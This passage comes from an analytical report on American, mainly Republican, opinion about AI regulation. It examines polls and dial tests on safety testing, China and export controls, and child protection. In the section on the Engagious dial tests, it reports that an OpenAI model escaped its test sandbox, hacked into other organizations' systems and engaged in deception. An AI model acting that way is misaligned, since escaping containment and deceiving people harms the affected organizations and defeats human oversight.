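| Government focus on safety review | Government focus on AI opportunity | 62% | 23% | 74% |
| Government-led standards | Company-led standards | 61% | 25% | 67% |
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI | No regulation | 56% | 24% | 73% |

Advocates are most likely to quote the 77%, which came from the question with the weakest alternative. "No regulation" meant that users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity and AI companies would face no new rules. The description of mandatory standards was that they would stop AI from helping to create bioweapons or evading human control. The institute says it paired most policies with their strongest objection, but this question did not mention slower innovation, red tape or China. When the alternative was something a Republican politician might propose, such as voluntary review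 or standards set by companies, support for binding rules was 61% to 64%.

Other questions described a policy, gave arguments for and against it, and asked whether respondents supported or opposed it. Republican support for testing holds up well against the usual objections. Among Republicans, 72% supported mandatory safety tests before release, even after reading that such tests could slow innovation and give government too much control, and 65% supported testing models for national security risks. Most Republicans also supported legal protection for employees who report dangers at AI companies (70%), a formal review process (66%), and giving the federal AI testing office a permanent basis in law (66%).

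Working with other countries on shared safety standards did worst, with 49% of Republicans in favor and 33% against. In the arguments given, supporters mentioned loss of human control, and opponents mentioned that China would continue without restrictions. By contrast, 72% of Republicans supported export controls to keep AI from adversaries.

A majority of Republicans chose a ban over no regulation, but only 18% chose it when they could have safety standards instead. The institute interprets the support for a ban as a refusal to leave AI unregulated, and the results support that interpretation. Similarly, 49% of Republicans chose to keep data centers out of their community when the alternative was to allow them with no AI rules, but 29% did so when the alternative included safeguards. On state laws, 47% would let states regulate AI until Congress acts, 20% would let them do so indefinitely,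 and 20% would bar them from doing so.

The institute's topline results include partisan gaps wider than the 11-point gap on export controls that it names as the study's widest. It calls partisan differences "negligible," but Democrats were 17 points more likely than Republicans to choose a ban over no regulation, and 12 points more likely to choose a formal safety review over light-touch oversight. Majorities of both parties chose binding rules whenever the alternative was lighter oversight or none, but Republicans are less willing than Democrats to slow AI down.

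The survey also cannot show that fear of catastrophe makes Republicans want these rules, because many of the questions mentioned bioweapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, and no comparison group answered the same questions without those words. A Republican might support testing because of Chinese hackers, dislike of technology companies or a general belief that dangerous products need checking. The survey found that 69% of Republicans expected AI to become a more important political issue, but this forecast about politics in general does not show whether AI will affect their own vote.

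### Warnings from executives and a real break-in

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) is a better guide to how conservatives react to the argument itself. The research firm ran dial tests of scripted messages about AI risk with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The first round was on July 28 and 29, 2026, and the second was on August 13 and 20.

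Engagious's theory was that the argument should begin with problems people already worried about, use the credibility this earned to introduce catastrophic risks, and then propose rules. In the first round, the evidence for catastrophe was that three heads of AI companies, Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Many participants took the talk of future disasters as conjecture or fearmongering.

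Between the rounds, more details emerged about a break-in that had happened in July. An OpenAI model had escaped the "sandbox", a closed environment meant to contain it during a test, and hacked its way into other organizations' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Engagious removed the three executives from the script and told this story in plain language instead. The new script had four steps:

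1. AI is already causing problems with jobs, data centers, children, privacy and "dehumanization".
2. An OpenAI model has escaped its test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception.
3. In the future, people could use AI to cause a catastrophe or to control others, and AI could itself become a threat to humans.
4. The government should therefore adopt specific safeguards.

The safeguards were Energy Department tests of AI systems, mandatory reports of dangerous incidents, a "kill switch", stronger export controls on AI chips, freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress does nothing, and more say for citizens over data centers.

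Engagious reported that the story had "a sizable persuasive effect". Most participants had not heard of the break-in, and many were horrified. Future risks that had seemed implausible in July now seemed like an extension of something that had already happened. The script also included an admission that AI risk sounds like Hollywood science fiction, and participants brought up films such as *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey* in response.

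Conservatives then accepted government regulation, but "grudgingly". In both rounds they preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general, because they distrust bureaucracy. Some conservative men worried that nothing would hold China back if the United States regulated itself, and most of those men favored a binding international agreement. An opposing script that promised great gains in health, food production and the economy also did badly because participants did not believe many of its claims.

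The executives were probably poor messengers. In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 74% of adults said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. A conservative may also wonder why people who think their product could kill everyone keep building it. Such distrust would explain why the warnings failed even if conservatives were open to the argument, but not why liberals reacted better to the same three men.

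The success of the break-in story is harder to establish. Engagious published no dial scores or group sizes, so readers must rely on the firm's judgment that the effect was "sizable". Engagious also made several changes to the script between the July and August rounds. It removed the executives, added the break-in, acknowledged that the subject sounds like science fiction, and replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which had done badly, with the claim that it is dehumanizing. Any of these changes could have helped. So could a difference between the July and August participants, which matters a great deal in groups as small as focus groups usually are.

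A randomized experiment with a control group could have distinguished between these explanations. Without one, nobody can tell whether the story changes the minds of one in a hundred Republicans or one in five, or whether it affects their views on regulation at all.

Focus groups are better at showing why a message fails. If conservative men and women in several sessions call a warning speculation, that is useful for a campaign to know even without a percentage. The groups can also produce ideas that no pollster had thought to test. Engagious had not expected to need a real example of AI causing harm, and the suggestion that conservatives want to hear about an actual incident rather than a prediction is probably the project's most valuable result.

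National polls show no sign that the break-in alone changed conservative opinion. Conservatives were no more concerned about AI ending humanity in September 2026, two months after the break-in, than in 2023. This doesn't refute the Engagious findings, because many voters may not have heard the story. Most people in Engagious's August groups hadn't heard it before the sessions. But those groups heard a sympathetic script and gave it their full attention. Voters who come across the story in the news will hear it in less detail, alongside OpenAI's defense and politicians' arguments about China.

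### Why a widely held fear can make a poor message

Despite the high levels of agreement, some researchers advise campaigns not to lead with extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a 2025 paper on how to communicate AI risk, tested messages on 1,063 people. Existential risk was the worst-performing theme in every demographic group. The paper suggests that people avoid thinking about death, have trouble imagining exponential growth and can't connect extinction to their own lives. It recommends talking about harms that feel more personal, such as lost jobs.

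This is compatible with 83% of Republicans wanting an off switch, since few are left to persuade. The rest may be the hardest to persuade, because they distrust government more or think the danger is invented.

People may also believe AI is dangerous but give the danger little weight. The Argument, an online magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026, and found that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026). More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or a quarter of all voters, did not name AI as a top issue. These figures combine the parties, but nothing in the other polls suggests that Republicans would rank AI higher.

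Those voters may not be indifferent. Someone who sees no way to prevent a disaster has little reason to base a vote on it, and a rent increase this month is easier to act on than extinction at an unknown date. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main worry about AI was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also brought up *Terminator* but said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it", according to the Los Angeles Times. The article does not give his party, but his answer shows how a person can take both dangers seriously and still worry more about the job.

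A campaign may not need the catastrophe argument to win support for its policies. In the first round of dial tests, participants backed all six safeguards whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. If that holds for Republicans in general, voters don't need to be convinced that AI could kill everyone before they support testing, so an advocate need not spend most of a speech trying to prove it. The argument might even reduce support if it makes the speaker sound alarmist to people who had been ready to agree.

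But a message that ranks last can still persuade. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* compared themes with one another, and it tested existential risk on the general public, not on Republicans who had just heard about a real break-in. The three versions of the frame may also perform differently. Voters need only believe a news report to accept that "an AI model escaped its test and hacked a company," while "AI could end humanity" describes something that has never happened. The dial tests give advocates some reason to use the message about the escaped model with conservatives, and to put it after the problems that conservatives already see.

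## China and national security

Warnings about China can lead Republican voters to opposite conclusions about AI rules. The misuse argument is that the government should test powerful models, make companies guard them and restrict exports, because China, other hostile states or terrorists could buy American AI, steal it or exploit its weaknesses. The race argument is that the government should leave American companies alone, because China will overtake the United States if rules slow them down.

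Both arguments appeal to a worry that is stronger among Republicans than among Democrats. In a May 2026 YouGov survey of 1,000 registered voters for American Compass (2026), a conservative think tank, 49% of Republicans and 21% of Democrats said winning the AI race with China was very important. Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* (2025) found that in March 2025, 80% of Republicans and 53% of Democrats considered protecting America's lead a worthwhile goal. Neither result shows whether voters would protect the lead with more regulation or less.

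### Keeping AI out of enemies' hands

Export controls limit what American companies may sell abroad. Those aimed at AI mainly cover advanced chips, whose leading supplier is the American company Nvidia.

American Compass asked about AI chip sales to China in two steps. Respondents first chose between an argument for allowing sales (American companies would lead the Chinese market) and one for prohibiting them (the United States should keep the biggest possible lead). They then read arguments for and against a compromise of selling only chips a year or two behind the best. At the end, 67% of Republicans wanted to ban all sales and 29% would allow only the older chips. Among Democrats, 50% wanted to ban all sales.

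American Compass campaigns for a complete ban, but its survey presented a serious case for selling and offered a moderate option, so the 67% is better evidence than agreement with a one-sided statement would be. The result also does not reflect a general wish to cut ties with China. Even among the survey's most consistent China hawks, 55% wanted Trump to use his meeting with Chinese leader Xi Jinping to seek a deal for more economic cooperation, while 24% wanted him to take a hard line.

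American Compass also asked people who favored restrictions to choose the best argument for restrictions. Among those who would ban all sales, 44% chose the argument that AI is dangerous, especially in the hands of the Chinese Communist Party. Another 18% chose the argument that China takes American technology and then pushes American companies out, and 17% chose the argument that America is in a race and should build the biggest lead it can. Many of the strictest supporters of export controls seem to want them because they think the technology is dangerous, though these figures combine the parties, and Republicans may put more weight on the race.

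On June 18, 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,023 likely voters about three bills in Congress. The results below come from its *Export Control Toplines* (2026).

| Bill | What it would do | Republicans: support | Republicans: oppose | Democrats: support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATCH Act | Hold companies in allied countries to U.S. rules against selling advanced chipmaking equipment to China | 77% | 7% | 59% |
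| AI OVERWATCH Act | Give Congress more oversight of exports of advanced AI chips and technology to countries of concern | 72% | 11% | 63% |
| Chip Security Act | Make chip exporters add checks and report signs that chips are going to banned countries or users | 68% | 12% | 57% |

AI Policy Institute director Daniel Colson says in *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026) that voters consistently put security ahead of commerce. Most Republicans did so in a separate question in the same poll, where 66% favored restricting chip sales "when needed to protect U.S. national security" and 25% preferred to help American companies sell more. But the quoted phrase assumes that restriction is needed, which makes it hard to reject. The questions about the bills also gave one-sentence descriptions with no objections, and most respondents were probably hearing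 of the bills for the first time.

Support was lower when the institute included objections. In January it asked about export controls on AI software and hardware for China, Russia and other adversaries, and added that critics say such controls could hurt American companies and push other countries to build their own AI industries. Republicans favored the controls by 55% to 21%. The objections may not explain the whole difference, because the January poll surveyed closely contested House districts and asked about a broader policy.

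In November 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia ousted its chief executive, Jensen Huang, over an affair with a Chinese businesswoman who was in contact with China's intelligence service, and Trump helped him return, according to Mint's *The Nvidia scandal is emboldening China hawks*. In a poll for *The Economist* on November 13–16, 54% of Americans thought the affair had compromised national security and 17% thought it had not, YouGov (2026) reported.

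Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, commissioned a poll on chip sales that month from YouGov Blue, YouGov's division for Democratic and progressive clients. Common Dreams' *New Poll* (2026) reported that voters wanted to pause Nvidia's sales to China and broadly supported investigating Nvidia, Huang and Trump. Those headline findings are about voters in general. A Republican could easily want to pause chip sales without wanting to investigate Trump, so the two results should not count as one measure of how hawkish the party's voters are.

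The scandal may have raised support for a pause temporarily, and a poll taken during it can't show how long the increase will last. The American Compass survey took place six months earlier, before anyone could have been reacting to Huang, and two thirds of Republicans already wanted to ban all AI chip sales to China. According to Mint, some Republicans in Congress have since tried to put tighter chip controls into the annual defense bill, and China was the first issue on which Republicans openly broke with Trump after the midterms.

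### From export controls to rules at home

A voter who wants to keep chips from China does not necessarily want the government to regulate American AI developers. The AI Policy Institute asked about both issues in two polls of likely voters, surveying 2,830 in ten toss-up House districts on January 17–21, 2026, and 3,969 in eight states with competitive Senate races on February 2–8. In both polls, 81% preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation (AI Policy Institute, *New Polling*, 2026).

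The House poll included about 960 Republicans, far more than most national polls. The table, from the AI Policy Institute's *Generic Toplines* (2026), gives their answers to five questions that mentioned security or adversaries. In the first row, "against" means respondents prioritized developers' freedom to innovate. In the other rows, respondents read arguments on both sides.

| Policy or priority | Republicans: for | Republicans: against | Democrats: for |
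|---|---|---|---|
| Keep powerful AI from America's enemies and maintain its strategic advantage | 78% | 15% | 62% |
| Require safety tests before release | 76% | 11% | 77% |
| Require AI companies to protect their systems from foreign governments | 69% | 16% | 68% |
| Reduce liability for companies that pass voluntary safety tests | 59% | 22% | 58% |
| Restrict exports of AI software and hardware to adversaries | 55% | 21% | 45% |

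The 78% is weak evidence that Republicans support regulation. The option combined keeping AI from enemies with "maintaining America's strategic advantage", and a Republican who wants no rules at all could choose it because they believe unregulated companies are the best way to stay ahead. The 76% for safety tests is stronger evidence because it concerns a requirement for American companies. That question also gave arguments from both sides. Supporters' arguments included stopping adversaries from exploiting unsafe American technology, and opponents warned about slower innovation and too much government control.

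Republicans were 16 points more likely than Democrats to say the top priority should be keeping AI from enemies, and 10 points more likely to favor export controls. On most AI questions, Republicans are more reluctant than Democrats to support rules. They were no more likely than Democrats to support rules for American developers, even though the questions about testing and protecting systems also mentioned foreign threats. Security arguments may have raised Republican support for these rules to the Democratic level, or the parties might have agreed anyway. Like the institute's June survey, this poll had no comparison group, so it can't show which explanation is right.

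### Staying ahead of China

Trump, Republican Senator Ted Cruz and David Sacks, who served as Trump's AI adviser, have all argued that regulation could cause America to lose its lead in the AI race, according to *Voters Prioritize AI Safety* (Swartz, 2026). Several pollsters have tested this argument by asking voters to choose between caution and speed.

In December 2025, Fox News (2025) asked 1,001 registered voters what the top priority should be for U.S. policy on developing AI. Eighty percent chose "careful development to address potential risks and effects within the United States", and 19% chose "rapid advancement to maintain a global lead ahead of China and other nations". Fox News reported that most Republicans chose careful development, but that they were more likely than Democrats to choose rapid advancement. Republicans and people who lean Republican made up 41% of the sample,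 so even if everyone who chose rapid advancement was in this group, which is very unlikely, no more than 46% of the group chose it.

This result is only limited evidence against the race argument. "Careful" is an appealing word, and Fox News did not tell respondents that careful development would let China win, so voters could choose it and assume that America would stay ahead anyway. The question shows that few people want speed for its own sake, but not what they would choose if they thought caution would make America lose its lead.

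In April 2026, Change Research, a Democratic-aligned polling firm, asked 2,702 registered voters whether they wanted stricter AI rules even if this meant potentially giving up America's lead to China. A majority did. Swartz reports that Republicans were more opposed than Democrats or independents, but that more Republicans favored the rules than opposed them.

A year earlier, the firm had described the downside as slower innovation instead. Change Research reports that voters preferred strict rules to make AI "safe and fair" by 62% to 20%, and that a majority of Republicans agreed. For the April 2026 question, Swartz reports only that Republican supporters outnumbered opponents. If Republican support fell below half, naming China as the likely winner may be the reason. But Trump had also spent another year arguing against state regulation, and the two questions differ in other ways.

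Other polls fit the idea that Republicans become less cautious when caution could mean falling behind China. In the Politico Poll, for example, MAGA Trump voters were no more likely to choose safety than beating China. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative workers who want limits on AI. More Americans supported AI guardrails than said it was important to lead China in technology, but this comparison is less useful because respondents did not have to choose between the two.

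The race argument seemed to have little effect on Republican support in the one battleground question where opponents used it. The question was about the bill to reduce liability for companies that pass voluntary safety tests. Opponents said that it could slow American AI and "let China get ahead", but Republicans still supported it by 59% to 22%, about the same as Democrats. Supporters said that the bill protected national security, so respondents heard a security reason on each side. The bill was also mild, since it rewarded companies for choosing to run tests. A warning about China might reduce support more for a proposal that delayed the release of new models.

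The AI industry has used the race argument mainly to argue for federal preemption of state AI laws. TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, commissioned a Morning Consult poll of 1,978 registered voters in November 2025. Early on, 71% preferred one national policy on AI and 29% preferred 50 states making their own. Respondents then answered a dozen more questions, many describing the drawbacks of state laws. When asked, 67% said they were concerned that this "fragmented system" would make it harder to beat adversaries like China. At the end, the pollster asked about national and state policy again, and support for one national policy had risen to 75%, according to TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025).

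The gain is small for such a one-sided questionnaire. Agreement with the China argument was high, but it must have come largely from people who already preferred a national policy, since 71% had chosen one before hearing the argument. The figures cover voters of all parties, so Republicans may have shifted more than these figures show. In any case, voters who want one national policy may want it to be strict.

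The question also didn't let respondents choose both a national policy and 50 state policies. In the battleground House districts, the AI Policy Institute asked whether states should be able to regulate AI even if the federal government also does. Among Republicans, 42% said yes and 45% said only the federal government should be able to regulate it.

### A 2024 survey that asked the same question twice

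The largest recorded shift against AI limits after a mention of China comes from a 2024 survey for America's New Majority Project, a group connected with former Republican House Speaker Newt Gingrich. The polling firm McLaughlin & Associates interviewed 2,000 registered voters online from May 11 to 14. It first asked whether they preferred policies that let Americans develop AI "as quickly as possible" or policies that limit its development.

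Respondents then read that if America slowed its work on AI, China and its ruling Communist Party could take the lead. The pollster asked whether this or rapid AI development at home was the greater risk to Americans' safety. Republicans chose China by 47% to 35%, while Democrats chose rapid development by 41% to 37%. The pollster then asked whether respondents trusted the Chinese Communist Party to comply with international agreements to limit AI, and 82% of Republicans did not. Finally, the pollster repeated the original question. The table shows the answers published in America's New Majority Project's *Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat*.

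| Answer | Republicans: before | Republicans: after | Democrats: before | Democrats: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put limits on AI development | 66% | 50% | 64% | 50% |
| Develop AI as quickly as possible | 19% | 35% | 24% | 36% |
| Don't know | 15% | 15% | 12% | 14% |

Republican support for limits fell by 16 points, too large a change to be explained by chance, since the same 740 or so Republicans answered both times. But support also fell by 14 points among Democrats and 16 among independents. If the mention of China caused the shift, it had about the same effect on people who were less worried about China to begin with.

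Every respondent heard about China, so the survey cannot isolate the effect of that argument. A control group would have answered the same question twice with something unrelated in between. Some people change their answers when a pollster repeats a question, and these respondents had a strong hint about which way to change because they had just read, without a counterargument, that slowing down could hand China the lead. The repeated question also began with "Now", which may have sounded like an invitation to reconsider.

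The order of the questions also makes the results hard to interpret. Respondents may have changed their answers because they feared Chinese leadership in AI, or because the question about agreements convinced them that China would ignore any limits. An advocate of regulation would need to answer each concern differently.

America's New Majority Project concluded from its data that the threat from China "can soften support for restrictions" but that rapid development was still a minority position. That is fair, since Republicans preferred limits by 15 points even after a questionnaire designed to make them think about China.

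### A randomized test of arms-race messages

An early experiment avoided the lack of a control group, though it concerned military competition instead of regulation. In Zhang and Dafoe's *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), 2,000 Americans took part in a test of messages about a U.S.–China arms race in AI. Chance decided which of four groups each person joined:

1. a control group that read no message;
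2. a group that read a pro-nationalist message;
3. a group that read about the risks of an arms race;
4. a group that read a message about humanity's common interests.

Everyone then said how much they agreed with two statements: that the United States should invest more in AI military capabilities, and that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an AI arms race. Between 12% and 14% of each group gave no opinion on each statement, and the messages did not noticeably change those shares. If one message had made many people stop answering, the remaining respondents would no longer have been comparable across groups.

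Respondents who wanted to spend more on military AI were almost as likely as anyone else to want cooperation with China. The correlation between answers to the two statements was −0.05, where −1 would mean that support for one always went with opposition to the other, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. The correlation was −0.12 among people who had read about the risks of an arms race and −0.06 in the control group, but with about 500 people in each group, that difference could easily be chance.

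These correlations are for respondents of all parties combined, so they cannot show whether Republicans in particular held both views. At the time of the survey, general support for developing AI was higher among Democrats than Republicans, by about a fifth of a standard deviation after Zhang and Dafoe accounted for age, education, income and other characteristics.

Respondents were also not very worried about the arms race at the time. They rated it about as important as bias in AI hiring tools, and about as likely to affect large numbers of Americans. A similar experiment today could produce stronger effects, because China's AI companies are much better known and AI is far more capable. It would also need to ask about safety tests or other domestic rules, since a voter can want both a stronger military and cooperation with China without having a view on whether a company should test its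 chatbot.

### When mentioning China helps

In two 2024 surveys, more Republicans favored caution on AI when the foreign threat was presented as a reason to be careful than when it was presented as a reason to move fast. In late June, the AI Policy Institute asked respondents to choose between two approaches. One was a "careful controlled approach" that would prevent the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States. The other was to move as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. Among Republicans, 75% chose the careful approach, according to TIME. Six weeks earlier, 50% had favored limits in the New Majority survey after reading that slowing down could let China lead.

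The samples and questions were different, so the 25-point gap does not measure the frame's effect. But the cautious choice protected Americans from foreign enemies in the AI Policy Institute's question, while in the New Majority survey it could help China. Dislike and distrust of the Chinese government could therefore lead Republicans to either answer.

Mentioning China therefore seems most likely to raise Republican support when a rule keeps something from China, such as chips, stolen models or a security flaw in American software, and most likely to lower it when voters think the rule would slow American companies while Chinese ones continue. The evidence that it can lower support is somewhat better, because the New Majority survey recorded a change among the same people, although it had no control group. The evidence that it can raise support is mainly high approval and the fact that Republicans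 favor export controls more than Democrats do. Those results could reflect views that Republicans held before hearing any argument.

Concern about China could lead voters to support or oppose safety testing. "Test AI models so that Chinese hackers can't exploit them" presents testing as part of national defense, while "test AI models before release, however long it takes" invites the reply that China won't wait. A campaign that cites China as a reason for testing also has to be ready for that reply, because it reminds voters of the competition.

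International agreements would address the fear behind the race argument, that only America would slow down, and conservative men in the Engagious dial tests favored a binding agreement for that reason. But most Republicans don't trust China to keep such a deal. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports that in May 2026, six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to act independently on AI regulation, while six in ten Democrats preferred coordinating with other countries.

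Export controls may be an easier answer, for a Republican audience, to the warning that China will win if America slows down. They can slow China without slowing American AI developers, so a campaign could present them together with safety tests as one plan to keep America ahead and make AI safer. Republicans support both policies separately, but that does not show that adding export controls would make them more willing to accept tests. An experiment could measure this by randomly assigning Republicans to read about safety tests either alone or together with export controls. Both groups would also read the warning about China.

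## Harm to children

Both supporters and opponents of AI rules can use China as an argument, but a story about a chatbot harming a child gives voters no obvious reason to leave the company unregulated. The child-safety argument covers three main harms. Chatbots may encourage a distressed teenager to self-harm. They may have sexual conversations with minors, while other AI tools generate sexual material that children come across online. Companies also offer minors AI companions, which are chatbots that act as a friend or romantic partner. All three harms involve products already on sale, so voters can worry about them without believing any prediction about future AI.

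### Why conservative family groups adopted the frame

The Institute for Family Studies first surveyed Americans about AI in 2024, when it asked adults under 40 about romance with AI. The institute promotes marriage, which gives it its own reasons to dislike artificial partners. By September 2025, it was citing more urgent cases involving minors. *Americans Want A.I. Safeguards By a 9-to-1 Margin* pointed to the suicides of Adam Raine, 16, who had discussed his plans with ChatGPT, and Sewell Setzer, 14, who had formed an attachment to a chatbot. It also cited a Reuters report that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to act romantically with minors.

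Another reason was regret about social media. "We made this mistake with social media companies," Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, said in Semafor's *Politicians couldn’t keep kids off social media. They’ll try again with AI*. The institute draws the same lesson from Section 230, a federal provision that has shielded social media companies from liability, and does not want AI companies to get similar protection.

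The moratorium on state AI regulation proposed in 2025 then threatened laws that family groups valued. The Institute for Family Studies warned in *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* that it would block a Utah law against advertising by mental health chatbots, laws that make AI companions disclose that they are not human, and bans on pornographic deepfakes. Protecting children therefore became an argument for letting states regulate AI. According to *Competing Republican visions for tech policy in the 118th Congress*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, a dispute between Ted Cruz, who supported the moratorium, and "kids-first" Republicans appeared to derail it in the Senate.

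Republican politicians also see arguments about harm to children as a way to make AI concrete. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri told Semafor that parenting "is where the AI revolution is most real to people". He and a Democratic colleague are trying to impose strict age limits, and criminal penalties on companies whose AI products have sexual interactions with minors or steer them toward hurting themselves.

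In a December 2025 survey of 1,247 likely voters, 93% of Republicans said parents, not the government, should decide what minors see online, according to the Rainey Center's *Empowering Parents Voters Support App Store Accountability*. They may still support regulation, since a parent who wants to make these decisions may also want the right to sue a company that ignores them. But the result suggests that Republicans would prefer a law that gives parents more control to one that lets officials decide what children may use.

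### The Common Sense Media poll

In May 2025, while the moratorium was before the Senate, Common Sense Media commissioned the polling firm Echelon Insights to survey 1,022 voters. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that campaigns for children's safety online, was leading 77 organizations against the moratorium. Its *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) reports that 95% of Republicans and 93% of all voters were concerned about children seeing highly sexualized AI-generated content.

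Few people would tell a pollster that they don't mind children seeing such material. The 95% figure means almost nobody needs persuading that the harm matters, but it doesn't measure which laws Republicans would accept to prevent it. The poll's moratorium questions are more useful because the poll asked about that one policy in several ways.

| What the question asked | Republicans against the moratorium |
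|---|---|
| Whether the budget bill should block state AI regulation for ten years | 50% (31% in favor) |
| Whether Congress should leave state laws alone because blocking them could roll back protections for children | 68% |
| Whether AI is exciting but risky, and states should not have to "sit on the sidelines" for a decade | 78% |

Opposition was 18 points higher when the question mentioned children than when it simply described the moratorium. That gap doesn't isolate the effect of the child-safety frame, because the version with children gave a reason to oppose the moratorium and, as published, none to support it. On the plain question, 19% of Republicans took neither side, and a one-sided reason could easily have moved many of them to oppose it. The statement about states sitting on the sidelines didn't mention children, yet it drew ten points more agreement than the one that did.

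### Trump voters on preemption and on children

The Institute for Family Studies polled people about preemption three times in 2025 with YouGov. On June 18 it asked 763 people who had voted in 2024 about "legislation that would block states from regulating A.I. for ten years". Of the Trump voters, 44% were opposed, 23% were in favor and 33% were unsure. In November, when Republican leaders were considering adding preemption to the annual defense bill, 43% opposed that, 25% supported it and 32% were unsure (Institute for Family Studies, *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations*, 2025).

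Unlike these two questions, one in the September poll of 2,000 adults mentioned children. It asked whether Congress should give higher priority to stopping states from passing AI laws that could burden companies and slow the industry's growth, or to passing guardrails to protect children from harms such as addiction, sexual exploitation and suicide. Among Trump voters, 89% chose the guardrails.

The 89% is the share of Trump voters who put the guardrails ahead of blocking state laws, though it is often treated as the share who oppose preemption. At most 11% put blocking state laws first, while about twice as many supported blocking them when the other two polls asked directly. Many supporters of preemption must therefore have chosen the guardrails. The two positions are compatible, since Congress could protect children and override state laws in the same bill. Almost no one was undecided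 on the priority question, whereas a third of Trump voters were unsure about preemption in June and November.

More Trump voters opposed blocking state laws than supported it, by about 20 points, but opponents were never a majority. The institute later overstated this opposition when it wrote that the White House policy of blocking state laws was "overwhelmingly unpopular with Trump and Harris voters".

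The September poll also asked about specific rules. The Institute for Family Studies found that:

- 96% of Trump voters would prohibit companies from deploying chatbots that have sexual conversations with minors;
- 92% would give AI companies a legal duty to act in their users' best interests, as doctors and lawyers must;
- 88% would let families sue if an AI product contributed to harms such as suicide or sexual exploitation in their child.

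Respondents agreed or disagreed with statements that mentioned no downsides, so the exact percentages matter little. The support for lawsuits is the most surprising result, because Republican politicians have often tried to limit lawsuits against businesses. A question that also warned of frivolous suits or higher prices would better test how firm that support is.

Support for restrictions extends to the classroom. The Institute for Family Studies' *Parents Support Pausing AI in Schools By 3-to-1* reports that 75% of parents in its 2026 survey supported pausing AI in schools and 25% were opposed, with support across the political spectrum. Yet only a third of Republicans in the Annenberg poll that summer expected AI to have a negative impact on education. Some parents may want a pause as a precaution, even if they expect AI to help students eventually.

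### The FabrizioWard memo

In a memo dated December 18, 2025, the polling firm FabrizioWard urged Republicans to "protect kids" through federal AI standards. Tony Fabrizio, who runs the firm with Bob Ward, was Trump's chief pollster in 2016, 2020 and 2024. The firm had surveyed 1,000 registered voters, more than 80% of whom supported a national law requiring AI companies to take reasonable steps to reduce risks to minors, according to Mediaite's *Longtime Trump Pollster Reveals Ugly Forecast for Republicans Heading Into 2026*. The risks included sexual exploitation, self-harm, cyberbullying and gambling.

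Democrats led by seven points in the memo's poll question on voting for Congress, and FabrizioWard said Republicans could turn this into a 13-point lead of their own by backing child protection. Fabrizio's polls had shown similar potential gains on other issues that autumn. The Washington Examiner's *Trumpworld thinks overturning this Biden labor rule gives GOP a double-digit midterm* reported a 12-point shift from a rule on secret ballots in union elections, and The Capitalist's *Trump Pollster Says Waging War on Alzheimer’s Could Deliver GOP 2026 Midterm* reported a 22-point shift from Alzheimer's policy. The three gains cannot be added together, so the AI figure is best read as a sign that child protection is popular. Democrats could back the same law, which would remove much of the Republican advantage.

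FabrizioWard described "state-by-state regulations" as the minority view and warned Republicans not to stand in the way of national standards. The Institute for Family Studies had used concern about harm to children to defend state laws. Both could cite accurate polling, because voters can want children protected without preferring that Congress or the states do it.

### The January 2026 survey

The institute's largest survey covered child safety alongside other concerns. Toscano and Stone surveyed almost 6,200 people, in a national sample and in six states: Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee, Utah and Michigan. They chose states with important upcoming elections or substantial AI laws, and classed all but Michigan as Republican. Unless stated otherwise, the figures below are for voters of all parties nationally.

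They first asked about AI in general, and 71% of voters called it either concerning or a big threat. They then showed respondents statements by five public figures, without the names, as described earlier. Toscano and Stone report these levels of agreement:

| Source of the quotation | Main point | Agree |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | People who build AI must use moral discernment and respect life | 60% |
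| Josh Hawley | AI works against "the working man, his liberty and his worth" | 44% |
| Sam Altman | AI will speed up science and greatly improve the quality of life | 38% |
| David Sacks | America must cut red tape and help its AI companies win | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen | AI may be civilization's best creation, and developing it is a moral duty | 32% |

Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI, also drew the most even split, with 31% disagreeing, compared with 18% for Altman and 21% for Sacks. The pope's statement has an advantage that has little to do with AI, since few people object to moral discernment. Hawley's 44% is more impressive because he made a harsh accusation that a cautious person might well reject.

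The quotations offer little support for the child-safety frame. Of the five statements, as Toscano and Stone print them, only Andreessen's mentions children. He called AI development an obligation to them, and his statement was the least popular. Mentioning children is evidently not enough to make an argument popular, at least when the speaker uses them as a reason to build AI faster.

**Companions.** Voters were more divided about AI companions than about sexual chatbots. When asked which view of AI friends for children came closest to their own, 63% were opposed, including 23% who would allow exceptions. Another 30% thought companions were all right if they didn't replace human friends, and 7% saw them as a solution to loneliness. When asked separately whether chatbots can be good friends for children, 48% said this was mostly or totally false, 8% said it was true, and the rest were unsure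 or didn't know about AI companions. A campaign against all companions for minors would therefore have to persuade more people than one against sexual conversations with minors, which already has near-unanimous support.

About 80% of voters wanted Congress to make AI companies legally liable for harms to children, and Toscano and Stone found strong support among Republican-aligned voters too. They then asked whether an AI company should face "major financial fines or penalties" for each of five harms.

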